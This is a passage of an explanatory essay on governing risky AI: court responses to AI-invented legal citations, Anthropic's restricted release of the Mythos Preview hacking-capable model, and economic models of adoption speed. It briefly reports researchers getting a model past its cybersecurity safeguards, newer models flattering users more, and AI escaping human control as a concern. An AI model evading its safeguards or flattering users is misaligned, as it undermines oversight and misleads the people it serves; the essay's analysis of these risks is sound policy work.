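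Penalties vary widely. A Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations was fined and referred to the state bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. But UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", over the objection of a judge who wanted a sanction.

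The share of American cases that led to monetary sanctions also fell, from 19% in 2025 to 9% between January and late July 2026. Langham (2026) counts 524 cases in 2025, of which 97 led to monetary sanctions and 59 to disciplinary referrals, and 668 cases in the 2026 period, with 58 monetary sanctions and 21 referrals. One reason for the fall may be that judges are lenient with people who have no lawyer, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Go Easy on Non-Lawyers' AI Mistakes* (2026) found in New York. Some of the 2026 penalties may also have come too late to be counted.

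### Disclosure orders

Some judges wanted a rule that applied before anything went wrong. In May 2023, while the *Mata* lawyers were still awaiting their penalty, Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text. Other judges issued their own versions. Each order applies only in the issuing judge's court, so lawyers who work in several courts have to look up each judge's requirements.

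The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a similar certificate from everyone who filed there, with or without a lawyer. It received thirteen comments, many of which said that existing rules already required accuracy. The court dropped the idea and posted a reminder on its website.

The same court later found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a single brief in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). The brief was part of an appeal against a penalty that a trial judge had imposed on another lawyer at the same firm for failing to investigate a client's claims. When the court asked for an explanation, the lawyer who wrote the brief blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI until the judges asked directly. They ordered her to pay $2,500 and said she would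 probably have paid less if she had been honest.

Elrod held that existing rules were "well equipped" for such cases, but also wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". Both statements can be true, because a rule can give judges all the power they need to punish violations and still fail to deter many people.

### Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, writes model rules of conduct for lawyers and publishes opinions on what the rules mean. It doesn't license lawyers, and its rules become binding only when a state adopts them. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024, applies the rules to generative AI. A lawyer who relies on an AI tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification" may breach the duty of competence. The opinion also covers client confidentiality, fees and the supervision of staff.

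How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. That flexibility has helped the opinion last as the tools changed, but it gives a hurried lawyer little idea of when to stop checking. For citations, at least, the appropriate check is to open every case.

Vaquill's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* notes that the opinion's text had not changed by October 2026 and that recent activity has been in the states. For example, California's bar approved new guidance in May 2026.

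### *Ayinde* and the duty of managers

English regulators had also published warnings by early 2024. In June 2025 the High Court decided that the profession had to do more than issue guidance.

*Ayinde* began as a homeless man's claim against a London council. A trainee barrister cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies of the cases, she drafted a reply dismissing the mistakes as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre that had hired her sent it. A judge ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were.

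The High Court set out three things in its judgment:

- Lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on somebody else who did, must check the results against authoritative sources such as the National Archives' database of judgments.
- Heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that their colleagues understand this. In future cases, the court may ask whether they have.
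- A public telling-off will rarely be enough. The court can also impose costs, refer a lawyer to a regulator, begin proceedings for contempt or, in the worst cases, involve the police.

Only the second went much beyond existing duties. It gave managers a reason to act before a mistake happened, because they might have to explain themselves afterwards.

The court found enough evidence to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister but chose not to, partly because the disputed facts would have been hard to settle in a short hearing. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* reports that the court referred the law centre's solicitor to a regulator and cleared a paralegal of fault.

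Mistakes continued after *Ayinde*. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Bureau of Investigative Journalism search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Not all of these involved lawyers or invented citations. In one assault case, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a transcript of interviews into a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a statement this way. The legal profession's regulators have no authority over the police, but the force removed the officer from frontline duty.

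### Evidence made by machines

A lawyer can check an invented citation by looking it up, but an AI program's finding that two faces match is much harder to check. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on enough data and reliable methods. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule covers an expert who uses AI, but doesn't clearly cover a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the program works.

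The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The public could comment on the draft from August 2025 to February 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said such evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal trials. According to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026), the Justice Department thought Rule 702 was enough and the problem was speculative. The American Bar Association called the new rule redundant.

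In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and rewrote it instead. The new draft applies only to artificial intelligence, because most commenters had found "machine-generated" too broad. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system works, and anyone planning to use AI evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) describes plans for a small conference on the draft in autumn 2026.

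The rule has no legal force yet. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it was more than three years from taking effect, which means mid-2029 or later. The committee had already spent three years on the subject. Castel could punish the *Mata* lawyers under existing rules, but a judge who doubts a facial recognition match may have to wait until the end of the decade for clear instructions. Some of the delay is useful because the comments exposed faults in the first draft, but in the meantime defendants depend on judges to extend a rule written for human experts to machine-generated evidence.

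### Have the rules changed behaviour?

A rising number of cases doesn't by itself show that the rules have failed. Suppose people file ten times as many documents written with AI but check them more carefully, so that the share containing an invented case falls by half. The number of bad filings will still rise fivefold, and it will appear to rise even faster if judges and opponents also get better at spotting them.

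The ABA's technology surveys found that 11% of lawyers used AI tools in 2023 and 30% in 2024. Langham's count of American cases rose only slightly faster over those two years, from 11 to 37. But in 2025 the count jumped to 524, about fourteen times the 2024 figure. Even if every lawyer in the country had started using AI that year, the number of users would have only slightly more than tripled.

Growth in the number of lawyers using AI therefore can't explain the whole jump. Each lawyer may have used it more often, and people representing themselves may have too. Charlotin also began collecting cases in 2025 and probably missed many earlier ones. Careless checking may also have contributed, but it's impossible to tell how much from the totals.

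The count has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The last figure is incomplete, because the quarter wasn't over and Charlotin finds many decisions late. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, courts had decided roughly 1,630 of the cases now in the database by 17 May, but the database listed only 1,455 at the time. The 19% fall between the first and third quarters is more likely to be real.

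Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, an article in Russian by Gubailovsky, supports this by describing Stanford research in which the newest models almost never made up references. Lee, who is less optimistic, says he was wrong to expect better technology to solve the problem by now, though many people still use older or free tools.

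Researchers could separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the technology by comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves. Both groups can use better models, but only lawyers face professional discipline. If the number of cases involving lawyers fell faster, that would be some evidence that discipline works, though lawyers can also afford better tools. Charlotin's database already records who filed each document. A random audit of filings, using Yin's approach, would be better because it would include mistakes that nobody caught.

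The type of error may also be changing in ways the falling count doesn't show. Elrod writes that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases, or false claims about what those cases decided. Looking up the citation won't expose these, because the case exists. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that his quotations were false and corrected the filing by deleting the quotation marks, but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

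### Is a duty to disclose AI use worth having?

Supporters of disclosure argue that a certificate makes people check their work before they file. It also shows the judge and the other side where to look, and it reaches people without lawyers, who may not know that chatbots invent cases. A false certificate would be easy to punish. In *Fletcher*, the court had to question the lawyer twice before she admitted to using AI.

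Opponents reply that a false citation does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it. They think another form mostly burdens lawyers who already check. People may also not know that they have used AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) reports that a British prosecutor cited an invented case in 2026, and that the Guardian understood it had come from an AI response during an internet search. Someone who mistakes such a response for an ordinary search result will certify in good faith that they used no AI.

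That last objection is serious, and it will get stronger as companies build AI into more search engines and word processors. A certificate is also worth little if nobody verifies it, as the Senate found in 1840 when steamboat inspectors were passing boats they had never boarded. Courts could instead ask everyone, whether or not they used AI, to certify that a person has read each cited case. They could also require a link to each case, which would make an invented one obvious before the judge read any further. This would add little to lawyers' existing duty, but people without lawyers might be learning of that duty for the first time.

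Punishment alone may also have had limited success because lawyers can't see whether their colleagues check citations. Bicchieri argues that norms depend on what people believe others do, and lawyers mostly hear about the colleagues who were caught. They learn from each headline about a fine that judges disapprove, but also that plenty of other lawyers still don't check.

### Who does the checking

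So far, most of the checking has fallen to people who already had other jobs. After *Ayinde*, the law centre told its staff to check every case a barrister cites for them. They had previously taken these citations on trust. Law firms have added AI policies, training and committees, but these may protect the firm more reliably than the court. The lawyer in Brinsa's account chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The court fined him $2,500 but spared the firm, which had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

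Opposing lawyers catch many of the false citations, usually at their own client's expense, though some judges now make the offender pay. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations. Such orders give opposing lawyers more reason to check, at least when the offender has money. Software can do part of the checking, and Charlotin has built a program that checks references automatically. He therefore has a commercial reason to make hallucinations sound alarming, but he told Robert that there were not many cases, "all things considered".

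Legal publishers now have to flag fake cases quoted in court opinions. When a judge quotes an invented case to condemn it, the quotation goes into the same databases that lawyers use to check whether cases are real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how a librarian found the text of a fake case in two of these databases in 2023 and reported it. The publishers replaced the searchable text with an image and added a warning, and they now have a regular process for doing this.

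## Claude Mythos Preview: holding back a model so that software could be repaired

Lawyers used ChatGPT for months before judges wrote rules about it. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic tried to give people time to prepare before a powerful new AI model became widely available. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Their task was to repair as many flaws as possible before criminals could get a comparable model. But the model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a similar model to everybody, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking.

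### Buying time for defenders

Staged release means giving a technology to a few chosen users first and widening access in steps. OpenAI did a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for spam and disinformation. It published a small version in February and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of strong evidence was reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the delay prevented any misuse.

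In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time available to prepare between when experts can see that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. She argues that this buffer has to end because matching an existing model gets cheaper every year. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). A government that wanted to keep a fixed ability away from criminals forever would have to watch smaller and smaller developers, and eventually people with one good computer at home.

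Toner suggests that companies could lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release a little, and that researchers could do so by getting better at predicting dangerous abilities, so that preparation starts sooner. Neither will be enough if AI improves too quickly or the defences take too long to build. Toner also limits the argument to people misusing AI, and is less hopeful that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

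Bernardi and colleagues sort the preparations themselves. Harm from AI follows a chain: somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and further damage follows. Staged release acts on the second link, the spread. Adaptation acts on the last three:

| Type of adaptation | What it reduces | Example for attacks on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
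| Avoiding | Dangerous use | International agreements to track down and prosecute attackers |
| Defending | The initial harm | Finding and repairing software flaws first |
| Remedying | The damage that follows | Backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid |

Anthropic's project was almost entirely about defending software, so a hospital with no backup generator gained little from the delay in releasing the model unless somebody also used the time to buy one.

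OpenAI has argued that society adapts to AI through early, gradual releases. It says people learn what AI does by using it, and that a company that keeps its work secret for years leaves everyone to face a bigger change all at once. British horses similarly got used to road engines through exposure. The argument is strongest when early mistakes are small and visible. It is weaker for a tool that helps attackers, because the public might first learn what the tool can do from a hack of a water company. OpenAI seems to accept this exception. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI was vetting security researchers before giving them a less restricted version of its GPT-5.5 model.

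### What the model could do, and who got it

Anthropic announced the model and the repair effort together on 7 April 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers repaired both before the announcement.

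These skills came from the model's general ability to write and reason about code. Other companies were also trying to improve their models' coding, so Anthropic expected them to have models with similar skills soon, and some might release theirs without safeguards.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three make devices or chips (Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom), and three sell networking or security products (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many people depend on, so that one repair could protect millions of machines. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain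 open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

By late May the partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 repairs

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The project's first progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives these figures for 22 May:

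| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Real, out of those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical, out of those checked | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, out of those reported | 75 |

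The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked first, because some maintainers asked for the model's findings straight away, so not all of them come from the 1,752 that people had checked.

Anthropic projected that the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked flaws are as likely to be serious as the checked ones. If the checkers started with the most convincing cases, the true number is lower.

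Much of the delay came before maintainers heard about a flaw. For each finding, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduced the problem, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report. As of 22 May, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

The maintainers then had to design a patch. Many are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-generated bug reports from other people. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time.

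The usual deadline helps to explain that request. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever is sooner. A maintainer who got seven serious reports on the same day and spent two weeks on each, one after another, would need 98 days.

Reporting flaws more slowly also carries a risk, because attackers might find them independently. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, so other people had evidently found some of the same flaws.

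Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is largely because companies can fix their own code directly, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal reporting process. A better model wouldn't remove that obstacle, but paying more people to maintain open-source software might.

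A patch also protects only the people who install it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write working attack code for a Windows flaw that was already public. An office that takes a month to install updates could be exposed for nearly the whole month.

### General release after nine weeks

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

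Seven days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as a model of the same class that the company had "made safe for general use". The company had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before, and government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get round the safeguards. Both statements may therefore have been honest, if the work was finished that week. But there was no agreed public standard for how strong the safeguards had to be, so outsiders had little basis for judging either statement.

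The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous requests. If somebody asked Fable 5 for risky help with cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious, and they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 with the classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Only the project's partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of these restrictions. The public could therefore use a model of this class without getting its full hacking ability, provided the classifiers worked.

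Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, according to the last count published before the release, which was 18 days old by then. Alan Coopersmith (2026) copied the count to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. If the aim was to have this software repaired before models of this class reached the public, most of the repairs were still to be done. After the release, people had to rely more on the safeguards than on the repairs for protection.

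Within days, on 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either new model, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody, including the defenders who were using Mythos 5. Anthropic objected to the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

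Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) adds that Anthropic opened a scheme for outside researchers to report ways to bypass the safeguards.

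The suspension was disruptive, but it showed that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. That is not possible with an open-weight model, because its developer has published it for anyone to download.

Anthropic had slowed the release of its technology but not its development, and it had a successor to Mythos Preview ready within nine weeks. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of wait, which would come before a powerful model helps to build the next one.

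### Reports kept outrunning repairs

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were recent, some maintainers had probably made repairs without announcing them, and the people responsible for repairs were overloaded. Later figures, from the version of the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November, help to test the first reason:

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
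|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later, so recent reporting can't explain the whole gap between reports and patches. Unannounced repairs and duplicate reports may explain some of it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company had found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them.

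Between the two dates, Anthropic reported a net average of about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. Some of those may be false alarms, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check.

Anthropic put more money into repair in August, when *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. Business customers could also have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but they couldn't give the model their own instructions. This is a useful refinement of staged release, because people can benefit from a skill without controlling it. The credits pay for AI, though, and can't directly pay volunteers to review its work.

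### How long such a buffer lasts

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. On that forecast, defenders would have roughly 8 to 14 months from the start of the project in April to repair software. A single rival could shorten that time by developing such a model sooner, particularly if it released the model without safeguards.

Open-weight models set the firmest limit on the buffer, because users can remove their safeguards cheaply. In late 2026 the best of them were some months behind the leading closed models. The buffer would have ended in October 2026 if they took six months to match Mythos Preview, or would end in April 2027 if they took a year. A fair estimate of the buffer for this ability is therefore six months to a little over a year, though a model's general performance is only a rough guide to its hacking skill.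 Attackers might need longer to run such a model cheaply. Toner says it often takes a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing centre can run on a powerful home computer.

Repairs will take longer than that at the present rate. Maintainers patched about 3.4 of the reported flaws a day from late May to late August and 3.1 a day from then until early November. At that pace they would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 outstanding reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. They won't need to fix them all, and they should get to the worst first. Still, a few extra months of delay would make little difference unless maintainers could also work faster.

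The buffer probably did more for the partners' own software. They could change it without waiting for volunteers, and Anthropic says that Palo Alto Networks put out more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. But the May update left out how many of the partners' ten thousand serious flaws had patches, so outsiders can't compare the two groups.

### Checking Anthropic's figures

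Nearly all of these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the model. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that the company withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, but gave no comparison to support this. Britain's AI Security Institute provided some outside evidence against his claim when it found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

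Some of Anthropic's secrecy is justified, because a full description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. As a partial substitute, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the description. Any change to the description would produce a different hash, so once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't rewritten them, but not to judge whether the flaw was serious.

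In late August, Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's claims with its public list of findings. Anthropic's dashboard gave a total of 421 patches, but the list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both the model and a maintainer had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received five reports and confirmed one security flaw. VulnCheck sells competing information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

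The difference in severity ratings is the most damaging of these findings, because the headline figure of 6,202 serious flaws is based on the model's own ratings. Garrity's doubts about the 90% accuracy rate are less convincing. They are based partly on the number of findings Anthropic had withdrawn, but Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details or learns that somebody had already reported the flaw. The accuracy rate is generous in another way, because it counts real bugs as correct even if a maintainer already knew about them or doesn't intend to fix them.

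Anthropic also pays the firms that check its findings, much as steamboat owners once paid their boiler inspectors. The software's maintainers check the findings too, and they have been more skeptical than the firms.

### Who got protected first

Anthropic decided which defenders received the model. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and security companies without access worried about falling behind those that had it. Selective access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. Several of the first partners were already doing business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services.

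It was sensible to choose partners whose security affects many people. Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of the partners added in June could affect more than 100 million people, and repairs to open-source software help everyone who uses it. But this approach favours large organisations. A small hospital running unusual software may be in more danger than a bank with its own security department, and the hospital had no public body to appeal to.

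In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be the best body to run large projects of this kind. In October it expanded its own vetting scheme to three levels of access, and security teams still had to apply to Anthropic.

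## How fast should a risky technology be adopted? Two economic models

Anthropic had no agreed way to work out whether nine weeks was the right delay between Claude Mythos Preview and a public model of the same class. Economists have tried to calculate such delays in general, and two of their models lead to nearly opposite conclusions. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, find that a society should often adopt a risky technology slowly, over decades, while Joshua Gans, of the University of Toronto, finds that it should often adopt one quickly. They disagree mainly about whether people can discover a technology's harms by waiting or only by using it.

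### Waiting for news of a disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. They first circulated the model in 2023, a few months after an open letter called for a pause in AI training. It works like this:

1. Nobody knows whether the new technology will cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Everyone starts with the same estimate of the probability.
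2. If a disaster is coming, it has a fixed chance of arriving each year. Every year without one makes people more confident that none is coming.
3. If it arrives, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become by then.
4. Some of those sectors can switch back to the old technology. The others are stuck, and their damage continues.

Schools are one of their examples of getting stuck with a technology. Once pupils use language models, it may be impossible to stop them, even if it becomes clear that they are learning less.

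A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year is greater than the loss it should expect from getting stuck. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

*N* − *O* > *pλs* × [*O*/(*r* − *g*) + (*D* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *G*)]

*N* and *O* are what the sector would produce this year with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, *p* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *s* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck with the new technology. The sector loses the old technology's output for good, and it suffers damage of *D* times the new technology's output while still producing that output. These two amounts grow every year at the rates *g* and *G*, respectively. Dividing each by the discount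 rate *r* minus its growth rate gives the value today of all its future losses.

Acemoglu and Lensman put numbers into the model. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. People start with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck, with damage ranging from one to five times their output. The two technologies start out equally good, and the new one then grows by either 2.6% or 3.8% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. Solving their condition year by year gives this path, as long as no disaster has happened:

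| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

The faster-growing technology is worth trying sooner, in about year 9 instead of year 18, because it pulls ahead of the old one more quickly. But by about year 22, it should be less widely adopted than the slower-growing technology.

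The reason can be seen in the most dangerous sectors, where damage is five times output. A sector that got stuck would lose four times its output every year, and the loss would grow along with the technology. That stream of losses is worth about 286 times this year's output at 2.6% growth and 2,000 times at 3.8%. However good the new technology is, these sectors shouldn't switch until the probability of a disaster has fallen below 14% at the slower growth rate, which takes less than nine years, or below 2% at the faster one, which takes about fifty. Faster growth also makes a few years' delay matter less, because most of the benefits then lie far in the future.

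This depends on damage growing in step with capability. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman try the model with damage of a fixed size. Adoption is then much quicker, and faster growth speeds it up, as it also does in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They argue that the harms people fear from AI mostly grow with capability, since a better language model can write better disinformation. That seems right for hacking too.

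The result is also sensitive to the discount rate. Growth of 3.8% is only just below the 4% discount rate, which is why the future losses look enormous. With a discount rate of 6% and everything else unchanged, full adoption takes about 31 years at 2.6% growth and 24 years at 3.8%, so the faster-growing technology is fully adopted sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption, but it won't always be. The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts for AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that the values to put into the model are hugely uncertain.

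### Taxes and sector bans

Private firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. In one illustration, a firm in the most dangerous sector takes into account damage of about 2.2 times its output, when the true damage is five times its output. Full adoption then comes in about year 31 instead of year 43, or year 40 instead of year 59.

Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A sector like that would be among the first to adopt AI when it should be among the last.

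A tax on using the technology can correct both problems if the government sets a separate rate for each sector. The right rate equals the expected damage that firms in the sector ignore. It is higher where firms are more likely to get stuck with the technology, and it eventually falls towards zero if people learn about the risk faster than the technology grows.

A single tax rate for all sectors delays adoption but can't change the order in which they adopt the technology, so it fully solves the problem only if the sectors that do the most damage to society also do the most damage to themselves. Otherwise, it may work better to ban the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and let the safer ones choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some such ban always improves on having no regulation, and that combining a ban with a tax is generally better than either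 alone. They call this kind of ban a "regulatory sandbox", a term that more often means supervised testing.

The government needs to know roughly how much damage the technology could do in each sector, which is hard to estimate early on. A ban requires less detail than a set of taxes, because officials only have to identify the worst sectors rather than set a rate for each one. But they also have to choose when the ban ends, and they need some test of whether the risk has fallen. Otherwise they may keep renewing the ban, as Parliament did with the Red Flag Act.

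### Learning only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of AI's harms. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

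His model has two periods. Suppose that using an AI system fully for one period brings a benefit of 1 but also does damage of 4 if the system is harmful. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful. A benefit in the second period is worth 0.9 times as much as one in the first. Let *x* be the level of use in the first period, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). If the system is harmful, the regulator finds out with probability *x*.

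First-period use is worth 0.2*x* on average, because the expected damage is 0.8 (20% of 4) and the benefit is 1. Full use in the second period would be worth 0.2 for the same reason. But if the regulator has found the harm by then, it can stop and avoid a net loss of 3. The chance of that is 0.2*x*, so it adds 0.6*x* to the second period. The total is:

0.2*x* + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.6*x*) = 0.18 + 0.74*x*

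This is highest when *x* is 1, so the regulator should allow full use at once, with an expected value of 0.92. Waiting would have an expected value of only 0.18, because the regulator would start the second period knowing no more than before. Even a regulator who thought the chance of harm was 30%, and so expected a loss in the first period, should allow full use to learn. The regulator should refuse only if it thought the chance of harm was above about 39%.

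Now suppose that nobody can undo adoption. A regulator who finds the harm can stop further growth but can't reduce existing use, so it avoids a loss of 3 only on the part not yet in use, 1 − *x*. The total becomes:

0.2*x* + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.6*x*(1 − *x*)) = 0.18 + 0.74*x* − 0.54*x*²

The best level of use in the first period is now about 69%, worth 0.43. Full use would be worth only 0.38. (A draft from January 2024 misprints the general formula in a way that would give 94%, but that level of use is worth only 0.40.)

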